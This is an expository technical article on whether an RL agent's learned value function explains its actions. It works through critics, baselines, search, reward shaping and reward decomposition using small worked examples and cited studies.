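# Reading a learned value function as an explanation of an agent's behavior

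## Value functions, policies and what counts as an explanation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. It is used in areas such as games, robotics and the training of language models. Many of these agents have a learned value function, which gives a numerical estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation or an action. People often ask why an agent acted as it did, and a value function seems to answer that the agent expected more reward that way. This explanation may or may not be true of a particular agent.

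The field that studies such questions is called explainable reinforcement learning. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2025) reviewed more than 250 papers and found no consensus on how to classify them. The main alternative to reading the value function is to fit a simpler model to the trained agent and read that instead.

### States, rewards and values

A state is a description of the agent's situation at one moment. In each state s the agent takes an action a, receives a number r, the reward, and arrives in a new state s′. The policy is the rule it acts by: a function from states to actions, or to probabilities over actions. The return is the sum of the rewards still to come,

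G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a feel for the size of the effect. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17.

Value functions are expectations of this return:

- The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows a given policy.
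- The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and following the policy afterwards.
- The advantage is Q(s, a) − V(s): how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state.

The return from a state equals the immediate reward plus the discounted return from the next state, so values satisfy the Bellman equation: V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]. Here E is the average over the policy's possible actions and the environment's possible responses. For the best possible policy, Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)], where the maximum is over the next actions a′. The action with the highest Q in a state is the greedy action.

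A small example from the same textbook has three states, 1, 2 and 3, in a column from top to bottom, with an exit above state 1 and another below state 3. The agent can move up or down, and either exit ends the episode. Stepping into the bottom exit gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0. The best policy is always to go down. With γ = 0.9, we can calculate the value of each state under this policy by working backward from the reward. From state 3 the agent gets the reward on its next step, so V(3) = 1. From state 2 it moves to state 3 with no reward, so V(2) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. In the same way, V(1) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Going up from state 3 leads to state 2 and is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Going up from state 2 leads to state 1 and is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. Going up from state 1 ends the episode with no reward.

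| State | V | Q(down) | Q(up) | Advantage of up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 | −0.81 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 | −0.171 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | −0.19 |

The middle row already looks like an explanation of why the agent goes down in state 2. Down has a value of 0.9, while up has a value of only 0.729 because it takes two more steps.

These numbers hold only for one policy, because every action value includes an assumption about what the agent will do next. Suppose the agent flips a coin at every step. The Bellman equation then gives V(1) = 0.45 V(2), V(2) = 0.45 (V(1) + V(3)) and V(3) = 0.5 + 0.45 V(2), which solve to about 0.17, 0.38 and 0.67. The value of going down from state 2 is now 0.9 × 0.67, or 0.60, although the step and its reward are unchanged.

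The discount matters too. At γ = 1 a detour costs nothing, and in state 2 both actions are worth 1. An agent that still goes down every time must do so for some reason that Q does not contain, such as a rule for breaking ties. (Going up from state 1 is still worth 0. The textbook puts every pair at 1, which overlooks the unrewarded exit.)

### What each learned part has to match

Outside toy worlds, nobody can tabulate V or Q, so a neural network called the critic approximates them. In PPO, a widely used training method, the critic minimizes the squared gap between its prediction and a target return computed from the agent's recent experience (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025, *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*). The target usually contains the critic's own later estimates, which is called bootstrapping. In the small world,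 suppose all estimates start at 0, each update moves an estimate halfway to its target, and the agent walks from state 2 through state 3 to the bottom exit. After one walk, the estimate for state 3 is 0.5, but the estimate for state 2 is still 0 because its target was 0.9 times the old estimate for state 3. After a second walk straight to the reward, the estimate for state 2 is 0.225, still far below its true value of 0.9.

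PPO is an actor-critic method, in which the actor, a network separate from the critic, holds the policy. Training makes actions with a positive estimated advantage more likely and other actions less likely. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) sets out the incentives for a single decision. The critic's score depends on the gap between its prediction and the reward, and the actor's score is the critic's prediction. Neither part maximizes reward, though the pair looks as if it pursues reward.

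A reward model, by contrast, stands in for the reward itself, mostly in the training of language models. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes a recipe in which people compare two answers to the same prompt and developers train a network to match their preferences. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model that *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses, sets the probability that people prefer answer y to answer y′ at σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where r is the network's score and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, so the fit depends only on differences between scores. The same training run may also include a critic, which is easy to confuse with the reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines the critic's task there as predicting the return that remains at each point of a half-written answer, so the critic predicts a score that the reward model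 will assign later.

A surrogate explainer is a simpler model, such as a decision tree, fitted after the agent is trained to imitate its behavior. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) describes the fitting as ordinary classification, with states as the inputs and the agent's actions as the labels. It cautions that "the explanation is still the approximated model, not the original policy."

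A critic is trained to match returns, a reward model to match judgments, and a surrogate to match actions. None of them is trained to match the reasons for an action.

### The case for reading the critic, and the worry

The critic still has several advantages as an explanation. It learns alongside the policy from the same experience, so nobody has to fit a separate model afterwards. It also predicts future reward, which a reward-seeking agent's choices should depend on. In some agents, the value function directly determines the action. Q-learning, the standard example, learns Q and then takes the greedy action, so "it went down because down had the higher Q" describes the mechanism. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, call estimating future reward a core component of these agents, but acknowledge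 that a single number hides which rewards the agent expects and when.

A critic may predict an agent's return without influencing its actions, just as a good chess commentator can forecast the result of a game without influencing the moves. This is a concern when the policy is a separate network.

Garcin and colleagues offer some evidence that the actor and critic keep different information. They trained PPO agents on Procgen, a set of procedurally generated games, and compared actors and critics that share their early layers with ones that don't. With separate layers, the actor's features carried 23% more information about the action the agent had just taken, and the critic's carried 48% less. The critic's features also carried more information about which training level the agent was in, and the actor's carried less. But both sets of features became more informative about state values,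 by 37% for the actor and 41% for the critic, so these results don't show that the actor ignores value. They also show only what can be recovered from the actor's features, not what the actor uses.

Some researchers accept explanations that leave out the agent's internal computation. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020), for instance, looks for the future states behind a preference.

### Behavior, outcomes and predictions

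Part of the difficulty is that asking "why" about an agent can mean asking about different things. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) distinguishes behavior (which action the agent takes), outcomes (what follows from that behavior, in particular the expected return) and predictions (anyone's estimate of that outcome, including the agent's own).

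Their example is a self-driving car that follows road signs, each giving a direction and a distance. The first sign points right and reads 10 miles. The car turns right, though the road to the left is just as long. The second sign points left and reads 2 miles, and a wrong turn there takes the car off the map. Each action has a reward of −1, and arrival adds 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second.

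If the signs are covered, the car guesses which direction to take. At the first junction it now goes left half the time, so its behavior changes, but its return is still 8. At the second junction it drives off the map half the time, and its expected return drops from 9 to 4. If the car ignores the distances, they affect neither its driving nor its return. An onlooker can still use them to predict the return, because 10 miles goes with a return of 8 and 2 miles with a return of 9.

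Tic-tac-toe shows that the features that influence an agent's behavior can have no influence on its predicted value. Against a perfect opponent a perfect player always draws, so the expected return is 0 from every position. Beechey and colleagues take a board on which the agent must block at the bottom center or lose. The opponent's two marks matter most to the outcome because they affect the agent's move. But neither they nor any other square contributes to the predicted state value, because the prediction is 0 for every board. A flawless state-value critic therefore cannot explain why the agent blocked. An action-value critic would do better here, since it would assign 0 to the block and a lower value to every other move.

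Anyone who cites a critic's output as the reason for an agent's action is claiming that the critic made that prediction, which is easy to check, and that the prediction produced the action.

### Faithfulness, fidelity and usefulness

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what actually produces the agent's behavior. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) explicitly requires the stated reason to contribute to the output. This suggests testing an explanation by changing only the thing it names and checking whether the behavior changes as the explanation implies. In the small world, the explanation was that the agent in state 2 goes down because 0.9 exceeds 0.729. If we overwrite the 0.729 with 0.95 and the agent now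 goes up, the explanation passes. If the agent still goes down, the values did not cause its choice, even though they may have predicted it very well.

For explanations that point to parts of the input, the common version of the test is erasure. Removing what the explanation marks as important should change the decision, and removing the rest should not. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that researchers in this field usually measure how much the agent's performance falls. But testing an explanation of behavior requires measuring the action, because the action can change while performance stays the same. For example, covering the first road sign makes the car's two choices equally likely but leaves its return at 8, so a performance test would reject a correct explanation of the turn.

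Fidelity is a weaker property. *ReShap* (2026) defines it as the percentage of states in which the surrogate and the original policy choose the same action, though the survey just mentioned uses the word for its erasure score. Two policies can choose the same actions while relying on different information. For example, one version of Beechey and colleagues' car might read only directions, while another has also learned that 10 miles means right. Both turn right every time when the whole sign is visible, but if the arrow is covered, the first guesses and the second still turns right.

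Something similar happens in large models. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) gave eleven language models yes-or-no reading questions, then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the median pair of models scored 0.72 for agreement on the answers and 0.45 for agreement on how the deletions shifted those answers. The gap narrowed after taking the correct answer into account and reversed where both models were right, so some of it reflects easy agreement on the answers. Also, unlike a surrogate, these models were not trained to imitate one another. Even so, the fact that two models give the same outputs is poor evidence that those outputs have the same causes.

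An explanation can also be useful to people without being accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it, even though the highlights would not show how the model reached its answers.

People's impressions of an explanation are also not a very reliable guide to its usefulness. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, asked 100 people to work out which of four goals a Ms. Pacman agent was pursuing. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time. People shown videos of the agent in similar situations were right 53% of the time. With a summary of the rewards that the agent's value estimate predicted for the next 40 steps, they were right 35% of the time, largely because one goal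 had negative rewards and could be identified from the sign alone. How well people felt they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), survey ratings also did not distinguish useful explanations from empty ones, although the useful ones clearly improved people's performance. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, therefore ask researchers to measure what people can do with an explanation.

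No one can check an explanation directly against an agent's true reasons. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers depend on proxies, whose results can differ between tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since an explanation may be faithful enough to rely on for some tasks or inputs but not for others. They also warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has tested it. Their example is attention weights, which are part of a language model and were accepted as explanations until later studies cast doubt on them. A critic is part of an agent in much the same way and needs the same test, which is to change its values and observe what the agent does.

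## How far the value function takes part in choosing actions

Changing a critic's outputs immediately changes the behavior of some agents but has no effect on others, because an agent may not run its critic after training. The table starts with the agents that use values most directly.

| Kind of agent | What picks the action after training | Effect of deleting the critic after training |
|---|---|---|
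| Q-learning, DQN | The highest Q | The agent cannot act |
| Search agents such as AlphaZero | A search that uses a policy and a critic | The search loses its evaluations |
| SAC | A policy trained to follow Q | None |
| PPO | A policy trained with the critic's help | None |
| GRPO | A policy trained without a critic | There is no critic to delete |

### Acting on the highest value

DQN (deep Q-network) is Q-learning with a neural network in place of a table. *Soft Q Network* (2019) points out that when an agent has few possible actions, it is convenient to define the policy from the learned Q-function, without a policy network. Such an agent chooses all its actions from the Q-function, except the random ones it takes to explore, so a greedy agent passes the overwriting test.

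Even so, a greedy agent uses Q only to find the action with the highest value. In state 2 of the small world, where going down has a value of 0.9, the agent goes down whether the value of going up is 0.729 or 0.899. The explanation "down was much better" therefore includes the size of the gap, which doesn't affect the agent's choice. *Soft Q Network* instead uses a softmax, which usually makes the probability of each action proportional to exp(Q/α). The temperature α controls how random the choices are. With a softmax, the size of the gap affects how often the agent picks each action. If the values are 0.9 and 0.729, it goes down 85% of the time at α = 0.1, but only 54% of the time at α = 1.

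### Consulting values during a search

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, has a policy network and a value network and runs both while it chooses a move. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, applied the same kind of search to language models trained with PPO. Before the model writes each token (a word or part of a word), the program builds a tree of possible continuations by repeating four steps:

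1. Starting from the current text, it moves down the tree, at each point taking the action with the highest Q(s, a) + c · p(a|s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s′)). Here p is the policy's probability for the action, N counts visits, s′ is the state that the action leads to, and c is a constant.
2. When it reaches a state that it has not explored, it adds the policy's most likely next tokens as branches.
3. The critic evaluates the new state, unless the text is finished, in which case the program uses the actual reward.
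4. The program updates the averages and visit counts on the path back to the start.

It then chooses a token according to the visit counts. The critic therefore influences the choice only through its effect on those counts, which also depend on the policy's probabilities.

For example, suppose the policy gives action A a probability of 0.8 and action B 0.2. The critic evaluates the starting state at 0.3, everything after A at 0.1 and everything after B at 0.6. With c = 1, no discounting and no rewards along the way, the first two simulations go to A because of its high probability. After eight simulations, B has five visits and A has three. With the same critic, the program would choose A if it stopped after two simulations and B if it stopped after eight. "It chose B because B had the higher value" is true of the longer search but leaves out the policy's probabilities and the search budget.

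In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, the model had to continue "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one ..." in a positive tone. The policy's most likely next word was "bad", but the search changed it to "person". Across the task, searching raised the share of continuations with the right tone by 34 percentage points when the target was positive and by 26 when it was negative. Picking the best of 50 finished samples with the critic helped little or not at all, so the benefit depended on using the critic during generation.

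The policy and critic were the same with and without the search, so the experiment tests fairly directly whether the critic takes part in the choice, although the search also adds some lookahead. Explaining the policy's original choice of "bad" by the critic's values would have meant citing values that led to "person" when the search used them.

### Training a policy to follow Q

A robot that sets the torque of its motors has infinitely many possible actions, so it cannot list them all and take the best. Designers usually train a second network, the actor, to produce the action. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier method, DDPG, in which the actor learns to output the single action that maximizes the critic's Q. The paper's own method, SAC, trains the policy toward probabilities proportional to exp(Q/α), the same softmax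 as before. For each state, training reduces the mismatch between the policy and this target, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

A trained SAC agent chooses actions using only its policy, not its critic. The critic is still usually a good explanation of how the policy came to favor an action, because the policy learned from Q directly. The two don't match exactly, partly because training alternates between small updates to each, so neither fully catches up with the other. The policy is also limited to a simple form, commonly a Gaussian (a bell curve), which has only one peak. If a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right and Q is equally high for both, the distribution the policy is trained to match has two peaks, and the policy tends to settle on one of them. The critic would then give a high score to a route that the robot almost never takes.

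SAC's Q includes both expected reward and a bonus for keeping the policy random. The value of a state is the average of Q(s, a) − α log π(a|s) over the policy's actions, where π(a|s) is the policy's probability of choosing action a. A state with two equally good actions therefore has a value α ln 2 higher than a state with one such action, or about 0.07 higher at α = 0.1, even if the rewards are identical. It would be wrong to say that the agent expected more reward in the first state, because the extra value comes from having more than one good action.

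### Why a poor critic can accompany a good policy

PPO's critic influences the choice of actions less directly. It estimates V, the value of a state, so it does not rank the actions available in that state, and it affects the policy only through the advantage estimates used in training. According to Liu and colleagues, most developers deploy only the policy and often neither save nor release the critic.

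Methods like PPO adjust the policy along the policy gradient, which is the average of

Â · ∇ log π(a|s)

over the states and actions that the agent meets. The term ∇ log π(a|s) is the change in the policy's parameters that makes action a more likely, and the estimated advantage Â sets the size and sign of the change. The simplest estimate is the return that the agent actually received, minus a baseline b(s), for which PPO-style methods use the critic's V(s).

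On average, the baseline has no effect on the gradient. Its expected contribution in a state is

Σ π(a|s) · b(s) · ∇ log π(a|s) = b(s) · Σ ∇π(a|s) = b(s) · ∇1 = 0,

where the sums are over actions. The first step uses the fact that π ∇ log π equals ∇π. The second uses the fact that the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so their sum cannot change. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, prove a more general version in which the baseline may depend on anything that happened before the action. If it depended on the action itself, b would not come out of the sum and the argument would fail.

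For example, the agent that flips a coin at every step has action values in state 2 of 0.60 for down and 0.15 for up, and a state value of 0.38. A single parameter controls the probability of going down, and ∇ log π is +0.5 for down and −0.5 for up when the two are equally likely. The table shows the average change to that parameter after each action, for three baselines.

| Baseline | Change after going down | Change after going up | Average |
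|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | −0.08 | 0.11 |
| 0.38 (correct) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 10 | −4.70 | 4.92 | 0.11 |

A baseline of 10 is far too high in a world where no return exceeds 1. With it, every step down makes going down less likely, and every step up makes going down more likely. The average update still favors going down by 0.11, because the changes after going up are slightly larger. The bad critic makes each update very noisy, so the agent needs many more samples to learn the same policy. It would be a mistake to read that policy's reasons from the critic, because the critic's value for state 2 would be very wrong even though the policy would be fine.

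### How critic error gets into the policy

The argument depends on using the full return. In practice, PPO usually replaces part of the return with the critic's own later estimates, which reduces noise. The shortest version of this advantage estimate is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

The last term is a baseline and averages to zero, but the middle term does not, because the next state s′ depends on the action. If the critic in the coin-flip example estimates state 3 correctly but values state 1 at 0.9 instead of 0.17, going down from state 2 appears to be worth 0.60 and going up appears to be worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The average change to the parameter is then −0.05, so the agent learns to go up, away from the reward, no matter how many samples it trains on.

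Schulman and colleagues' method, generalized advantage estimation, controls how much the advantage estimate relies on the critic. It adds up the δ terms from successive steps, multiplying each later term by a further factor of γλ. At λ = 1 the sum is the full return minus V(s), and an inaccurate critic causes no bias. At λ = 0 only the first δ remains, and the estimate is unbiased only if the critic is accurate. In the sum, the critic's value for the next state has a weight of γ(1 − λ). At γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.96 this weight is about 0.04, compared with 0.99 at λ = 0, though the critic's values for later states also contribute, with gradually smaller weights.

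In Schulman and colleagues' experiments with a simulated two-legged walker, values of λ from 0.96 to 0.99 worked best, while λ = 0 led to too much bias and poor results. So well-tuned agents of this type are only partly protected from their critics' mistakes.

Critic quality can also strongly affect which policy the agent learns. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (Wang, Zhang and Gao, 2025) reports that giving the critic more updates per round of training was enough for the basic policy gradient method, which usually does much worse than PPO, to match or outperform PPO on standard simulated control tasks. The paper also reports that PPO failed on a hopping-robot task when it used each batch of data whole instead of in small pieces, and that its critic was then very inaccurate. This is weaker evidence, because using whole batches also reduces the number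 of policy updates. These results are consistent with the baseline argument, which is about the average over unlimited samples, whereas real training has few samples and also uses the critic's estimates for later states.

Garcin and colleagues found that the critic can also influence the agent by changing where it goes during training. They gave an additional training task to a PPO critic that was entirely separate from the actor. The observations that the agent collected then tended to contain more information of the kind the task emphasized. For instance, when the task emphasized state values, the observations became more informative about value. The actor's features captured about the same fraction of that information as before, so the critic apparently hadn't changed how the actor processed what it saw.

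Even a perfect state-value critic can be useless for choosing actions. In Garcin and colleagues' example, an agent on an assembly line earns the same reward for accepting a good part as for rejecting a defective one. The value of a state under the best policy therefore depends on how many parts are left and not on whether the current part is defective, which is all the agent needs to know to choose the right action.

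### Training without a critic

GRPO, a method developed for language models, removes the critic. As *Follow the Winners* (2026) describes it, the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt. Each answer's advantage is its return minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the advantages are about 1.73 for the first and −0.58 for the others. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that PPO gives each token its own advantage, while GRPO gives the whole answer a single advantage. Every token in the successful answer therefore gets 1.73, including any that did not affect the score.

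Learning from sampled returns without a critic goes back to REINFORCE, an early policy gradient method, and *GR2PO* (2026) extended the group version to simulated robots. The group mean roughly estimates the prompt's value under the current policy, but training uses it once and discards it. Researchers could still train a value function on the finished model's answers. It might predict scores well, but like a surrogate explainer, it would have played no part in producing the behavior.

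### What behavior leaves undetermined

Even when values determine an agent's actions, the actions reveal only part of those values. Reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide learning, demonstrates this most clearly. Careless shaping can change what the agent does. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts a case in which a simulated bicycle received a bonus for riding toward its goal but no penalty for riding away. It rode in circles near its starting point, collecting the bonus on every lap.

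Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this problem. It uses a function Φ, the potential, that assigns a number to each state, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Without discounting, the bonuses around any loop add up to zero because the agent ends at the same potential it started with. They proved that the best policies stay the same whatever Φ is. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, this is the only kind of change guaranteed to preserve the best policies without further knowledge of the environment.

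The reason is that the added rewards cancel along any path. From state s₀ they are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = −Φ(s₀),

as long as the potential is zero where the episode ends. Every action value in a state therefore changes by the same amount, from Q(s, a) to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Klassen points out that this holds for every policy, not only the best one.

Take two states, A and B, with two actions each, and let Φ be 0 at A and 10 at B.

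| State | Action | Original Q | Φ | Q after shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | first | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| A | second | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| B | first | 8 | 10 | −2 |
| B | second | 6 | 10 | −4 |

With the original rewards, an agent that acts greedily has a value of 5 in A and 8 in B, so B looks better by 3. After shaping, the values are 5 and −2, so B looks worse by 7. But the best actions are still the second in A and the first in B, each by a margin of 2. A softmax agent's action probabilities also stay the same, because they depend only on these margins. The true advantages don't change either, as Schulman and colleagues show. Two agents trained on these two reward functions could therefore behave identically even if their critics, both accurate, gave the higher value to different states.

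If the potential in the small world equals the original state value, shaping reduces the value of every state to 0. Going up from state 2 now brings an immediate reward of 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171, the same as its advantage before shaping. Comparing only the values of the next states would reveal no reason to go down, since both are 0 and the whole difference is now in the immediate reward. With a state-value critic like PPO's, explaining a choice therefore requires comparing r + γV(s′) across the possible actions, not just V(s′).

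The same ambiguity can arise without any shaping. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner receiving shaping rewards makes the same updates as an ordinary learner whose initial Q-values include the potential. For a broad class of policies, the two are indistinguishable by their behavior, even during learning. Part of a critic's preference for one state over another early in training may therefore be left over from its initial values.

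Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much an observer could recover from unlimited observations of behavior in a finite environment, depending on how the agent uses its values. If it is a softmax agent with a known temperature α, the observer can calculate the exact differences between action values in a state from the action probabilities, because log π(a|s) − log π(a′|s) = (Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′))/α. The observer cannot detect a constant added to all the values in that state. If the agent always takes the best action, even the sizes of the differences remain unknown. The greedy agent in state A would do the same if its values were 3 and 5, 4.9 and 5, or −100 and 5.

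Even the complete Q-function does not show which outcomes earned the reward. If everything else is equal, an action that always brings a reward of 1 has the same Q-value as one that brings 0 or 2 with equal probability. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the reward can depend on where an action leads, and the probabilities of reaching those destinations change, the old Q-function puts essentially no limits on the action's new expected reward.

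Behavior is therefore tied much more closely to differences in value between actions in one state than to differences between states. The agent's choices can support or contradict the claim "It went down because down was better here." They can test "It prefers being in B to being in A" only if the agent is somewhere it can choose between the two, and then the comparison is again between two actions in one state. Someone who knows the training reward can still check a critic's values for A and B against the returns that follow, but this tests how well the critic predicts returns.

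## Splitting values by type of reward

A racing agent that swerves may be heading for the finish or avoiding an obstacle, and a single Q-value for swerving does not distinguish the two. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) proposes keeping the types of reward separate. The designer writes the reward as a sum of meaningful parts, and for each part the agent learns a component Q-function, which gives the value of an action counting only that type of reward. Many reward functions are already sums. For example, OpenAI's agents for the video game Dota 2 learned from a total of more than ten quantities, including kills, deaths and net worth.

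### Why the parts add up

Suppose the reward is R(s, a) = Σᵢ Rᵢ(s, a), where i runs over the types of reward. Then under any policy

Q(s, a) = E[Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ Rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)] = Σᵢ E[Σₜ γᵗ Rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)] = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, a).

The middle step reorders the sums and uses the fact that the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) proves a version where each type has a weight wᵢ, so Q = Σᵢ wᵢQᵢ. Each part can be a complicated function of the state, as long as the designer adds the parts together.

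The derivation works only if every component refers to the same policy. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of what happens otherwise. In a version with numbers, an agent can take a gold coin worth 1, take a silver coin worth 0.8, or wait. Taking either coin ends the episode, and γ = 0.9. The best policy takes the gold at once. If the agent waits for one step and then follows that policy, its return is 0.9, all of it from gold, so the silver component of waiting is 0. But if we calculate the silver component assuming the agent will take the silver coin next, that component is 0.72 and the total value of waiting is 1.62. This is more than either coin is worth, because the total counts both coins and the agent can take only one.

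### Three ways to learn the components

Juozapaitis and colleagues compare three learning methods. In each of them, the agent takes action a in state s, receives a reward rᵢ of each type and arrives in state s′. The method then moves every component Qᵢ(s, a) toward the target

rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a′).

The methods differ only in the next action a′:

- HRA (hybrid reward architecture) uses the action that is best for component i alone.
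- drSARSA (decomposed reward SARSA) uses the action that the agent actually takes next, including any random exploratory move.
- drQ (decomposed reward Q-learning) uses the action with the highest total over all components.

The table shows what each method would eventually learn about waiting in the coin example. The drSARSA entries are for an agent that picks one of the three actions at random 30% of the time.

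| Method | Gold component of waiting | Silver component of waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRA | 0.90 | 0.72 | 1.62 |
| drSARSA | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.87 |
| drQ | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |

Taking the gold coin is worth 1 under all three methods. The drSARSA and drQ agents therefore take it, while the HRA agent waits forever and gets nothing.

In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) introduced HRA to speed up learning rather than to explain behavior. A value function for one fruit in a maze is much simpler than one for all the fruits together. HRA scored above human level on Ms. Pac-Man, but they acknowledge that the sum of its components' values differs from the true best values and generally doesn't lead to the best policy. On a fruit-collecting task, they got better results from a variant in which every component assumes that the agent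 will move at random from the next step on. These components add up exactly because they all assume the same policy, but the agent doesn't follow that policy. Laroche and colleagues found that such an agent was poor at collecting fruit near ghosts, where an agent moving at random would often get caught.

drSARSA goes back to Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, who gave each type of reward to a separate subagent and let an arbitrator choose the action with the highest total. Its components are correct for the policy that the agent follows during training. After training, though, designers usually switch off the random moves, and the components then describe a clumsier agent than the one that is acting. This is why the drSARSA row includes 0.08 of silver that the finished agent would never collect.

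The same thing happened in a strategy game that Anderson, Dodge and colleagues built for a user study in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019). The agent had six reward types, including damage to friendly forts, and trained on 30,000 games with drSARSA. By the end, it appeared to attack friendly units only when it had no other option. Yet its friendly-damage components were strongly negative even for many attacks on enemies, because it had kept making random attacks in training. Eight of the 124 participants noticed this, all of whom had seen the component values. Exploring less would not solve the problem, as Juozapaitis and colleagues point out, because an explanation also needs accurate values for the actions the agent rejects, and the agent has to try those actions to learn their values.

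drQ avoids both errors, and Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that it finds the correct components. The conditions are the usual ones for Q-learning. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. Every Qᵢ(s, a) then converges, with probability 1, to the component value of the best policy.

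The total converges because adding up the drQ updates gives the ordinary Q-learning update. Convergence is harder to prove for the individual components. Standard proofs rely on updates that shrink the error by a fixed factor, but a component's updates are not guaranteed to do this early in training, since its target depends on which action currently has the highest total. The proof shows that the guarantee holds after a finite number of updates.

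The theorem assumes there is a single best policy. If both coins were worth 1, taking either would be optimal, and the 0.9 for waiting could be all gold or all silver depending on how the agent breaks the tie. The theorem also applies only to values stored in a table, with a separate entry for every state, action and component. For larger problems, Juozapaitis and colleagues combine drQ with DQN, using a neural network for each component, but they have no proof for this version. Laroche and colleagues, who studied the same update rule, add that the guarantee fails if each component's values are computed from only part of the state, because that part isn't enough to determine which action is best for the total.

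drQ is still in use as a method of explanation. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026), a survey, presents it as the way to decompose rewards for agents that manage wireless networks. Other researchers use the additive property to make learning easier. *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* (2026), for example, splits a critic into one value per goal, so that a network of fixed size can handle a sequence of any number of goals.

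### Checking the components against exact values

Juozapaitis and colleagues tested the three methods in Cliffworld, a grid with cliffs, a monster, gold bars and two treasures. The gold adds 10, the lower treasure adds 15, the upper treasure adds 1, and a cliff subtracts 10. Reaching a cliff, the monster or a treasure ends the episode. The grid is small enough to calculate every value exactly. At intervals during training, the researchers computed the true component values of the agent's current greedy policy and measured the average error of the learned values.

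For drQ and drSARSA the gap shrank to almost nothing, and both agents learned the best policy, which goes around the cliffs to the lower treasure. HRA's gap stayed large. In the cell directly below the treasure, its agent kept moving right into the wall, which left it in the same cell until the episode ended.

The component values explain why the agent keeps hitting the wall. Moving up ends the episode, with a treasure value of 15 and a gold value of 0. Moving right leaves the agent where it is. HRA computes the treasure value of moving right as if the agent will go up on the next step, which at γ = 0.99 gives 0.99 × 15 = 14.85. It computes the gold value as if the agent will fetch the gold. If that gold value is above 0.15, moving right has a higher total than taking the treasure, so the agent hits the wall. It then faces the same choice and hits the wall again.

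HRA's chart correctly shows what produces the agent's action, but it is false as a forecast, because the agent never gets the gold. The agent chooses by adding up these components, and it would go up if we overwrote the gold values with 0. So we can say that it moved right because its gold component was higher there, but not that it moved right because that leads to gold. Juozapaitis and colleagues diagnosed the failure by reading the components in this way.

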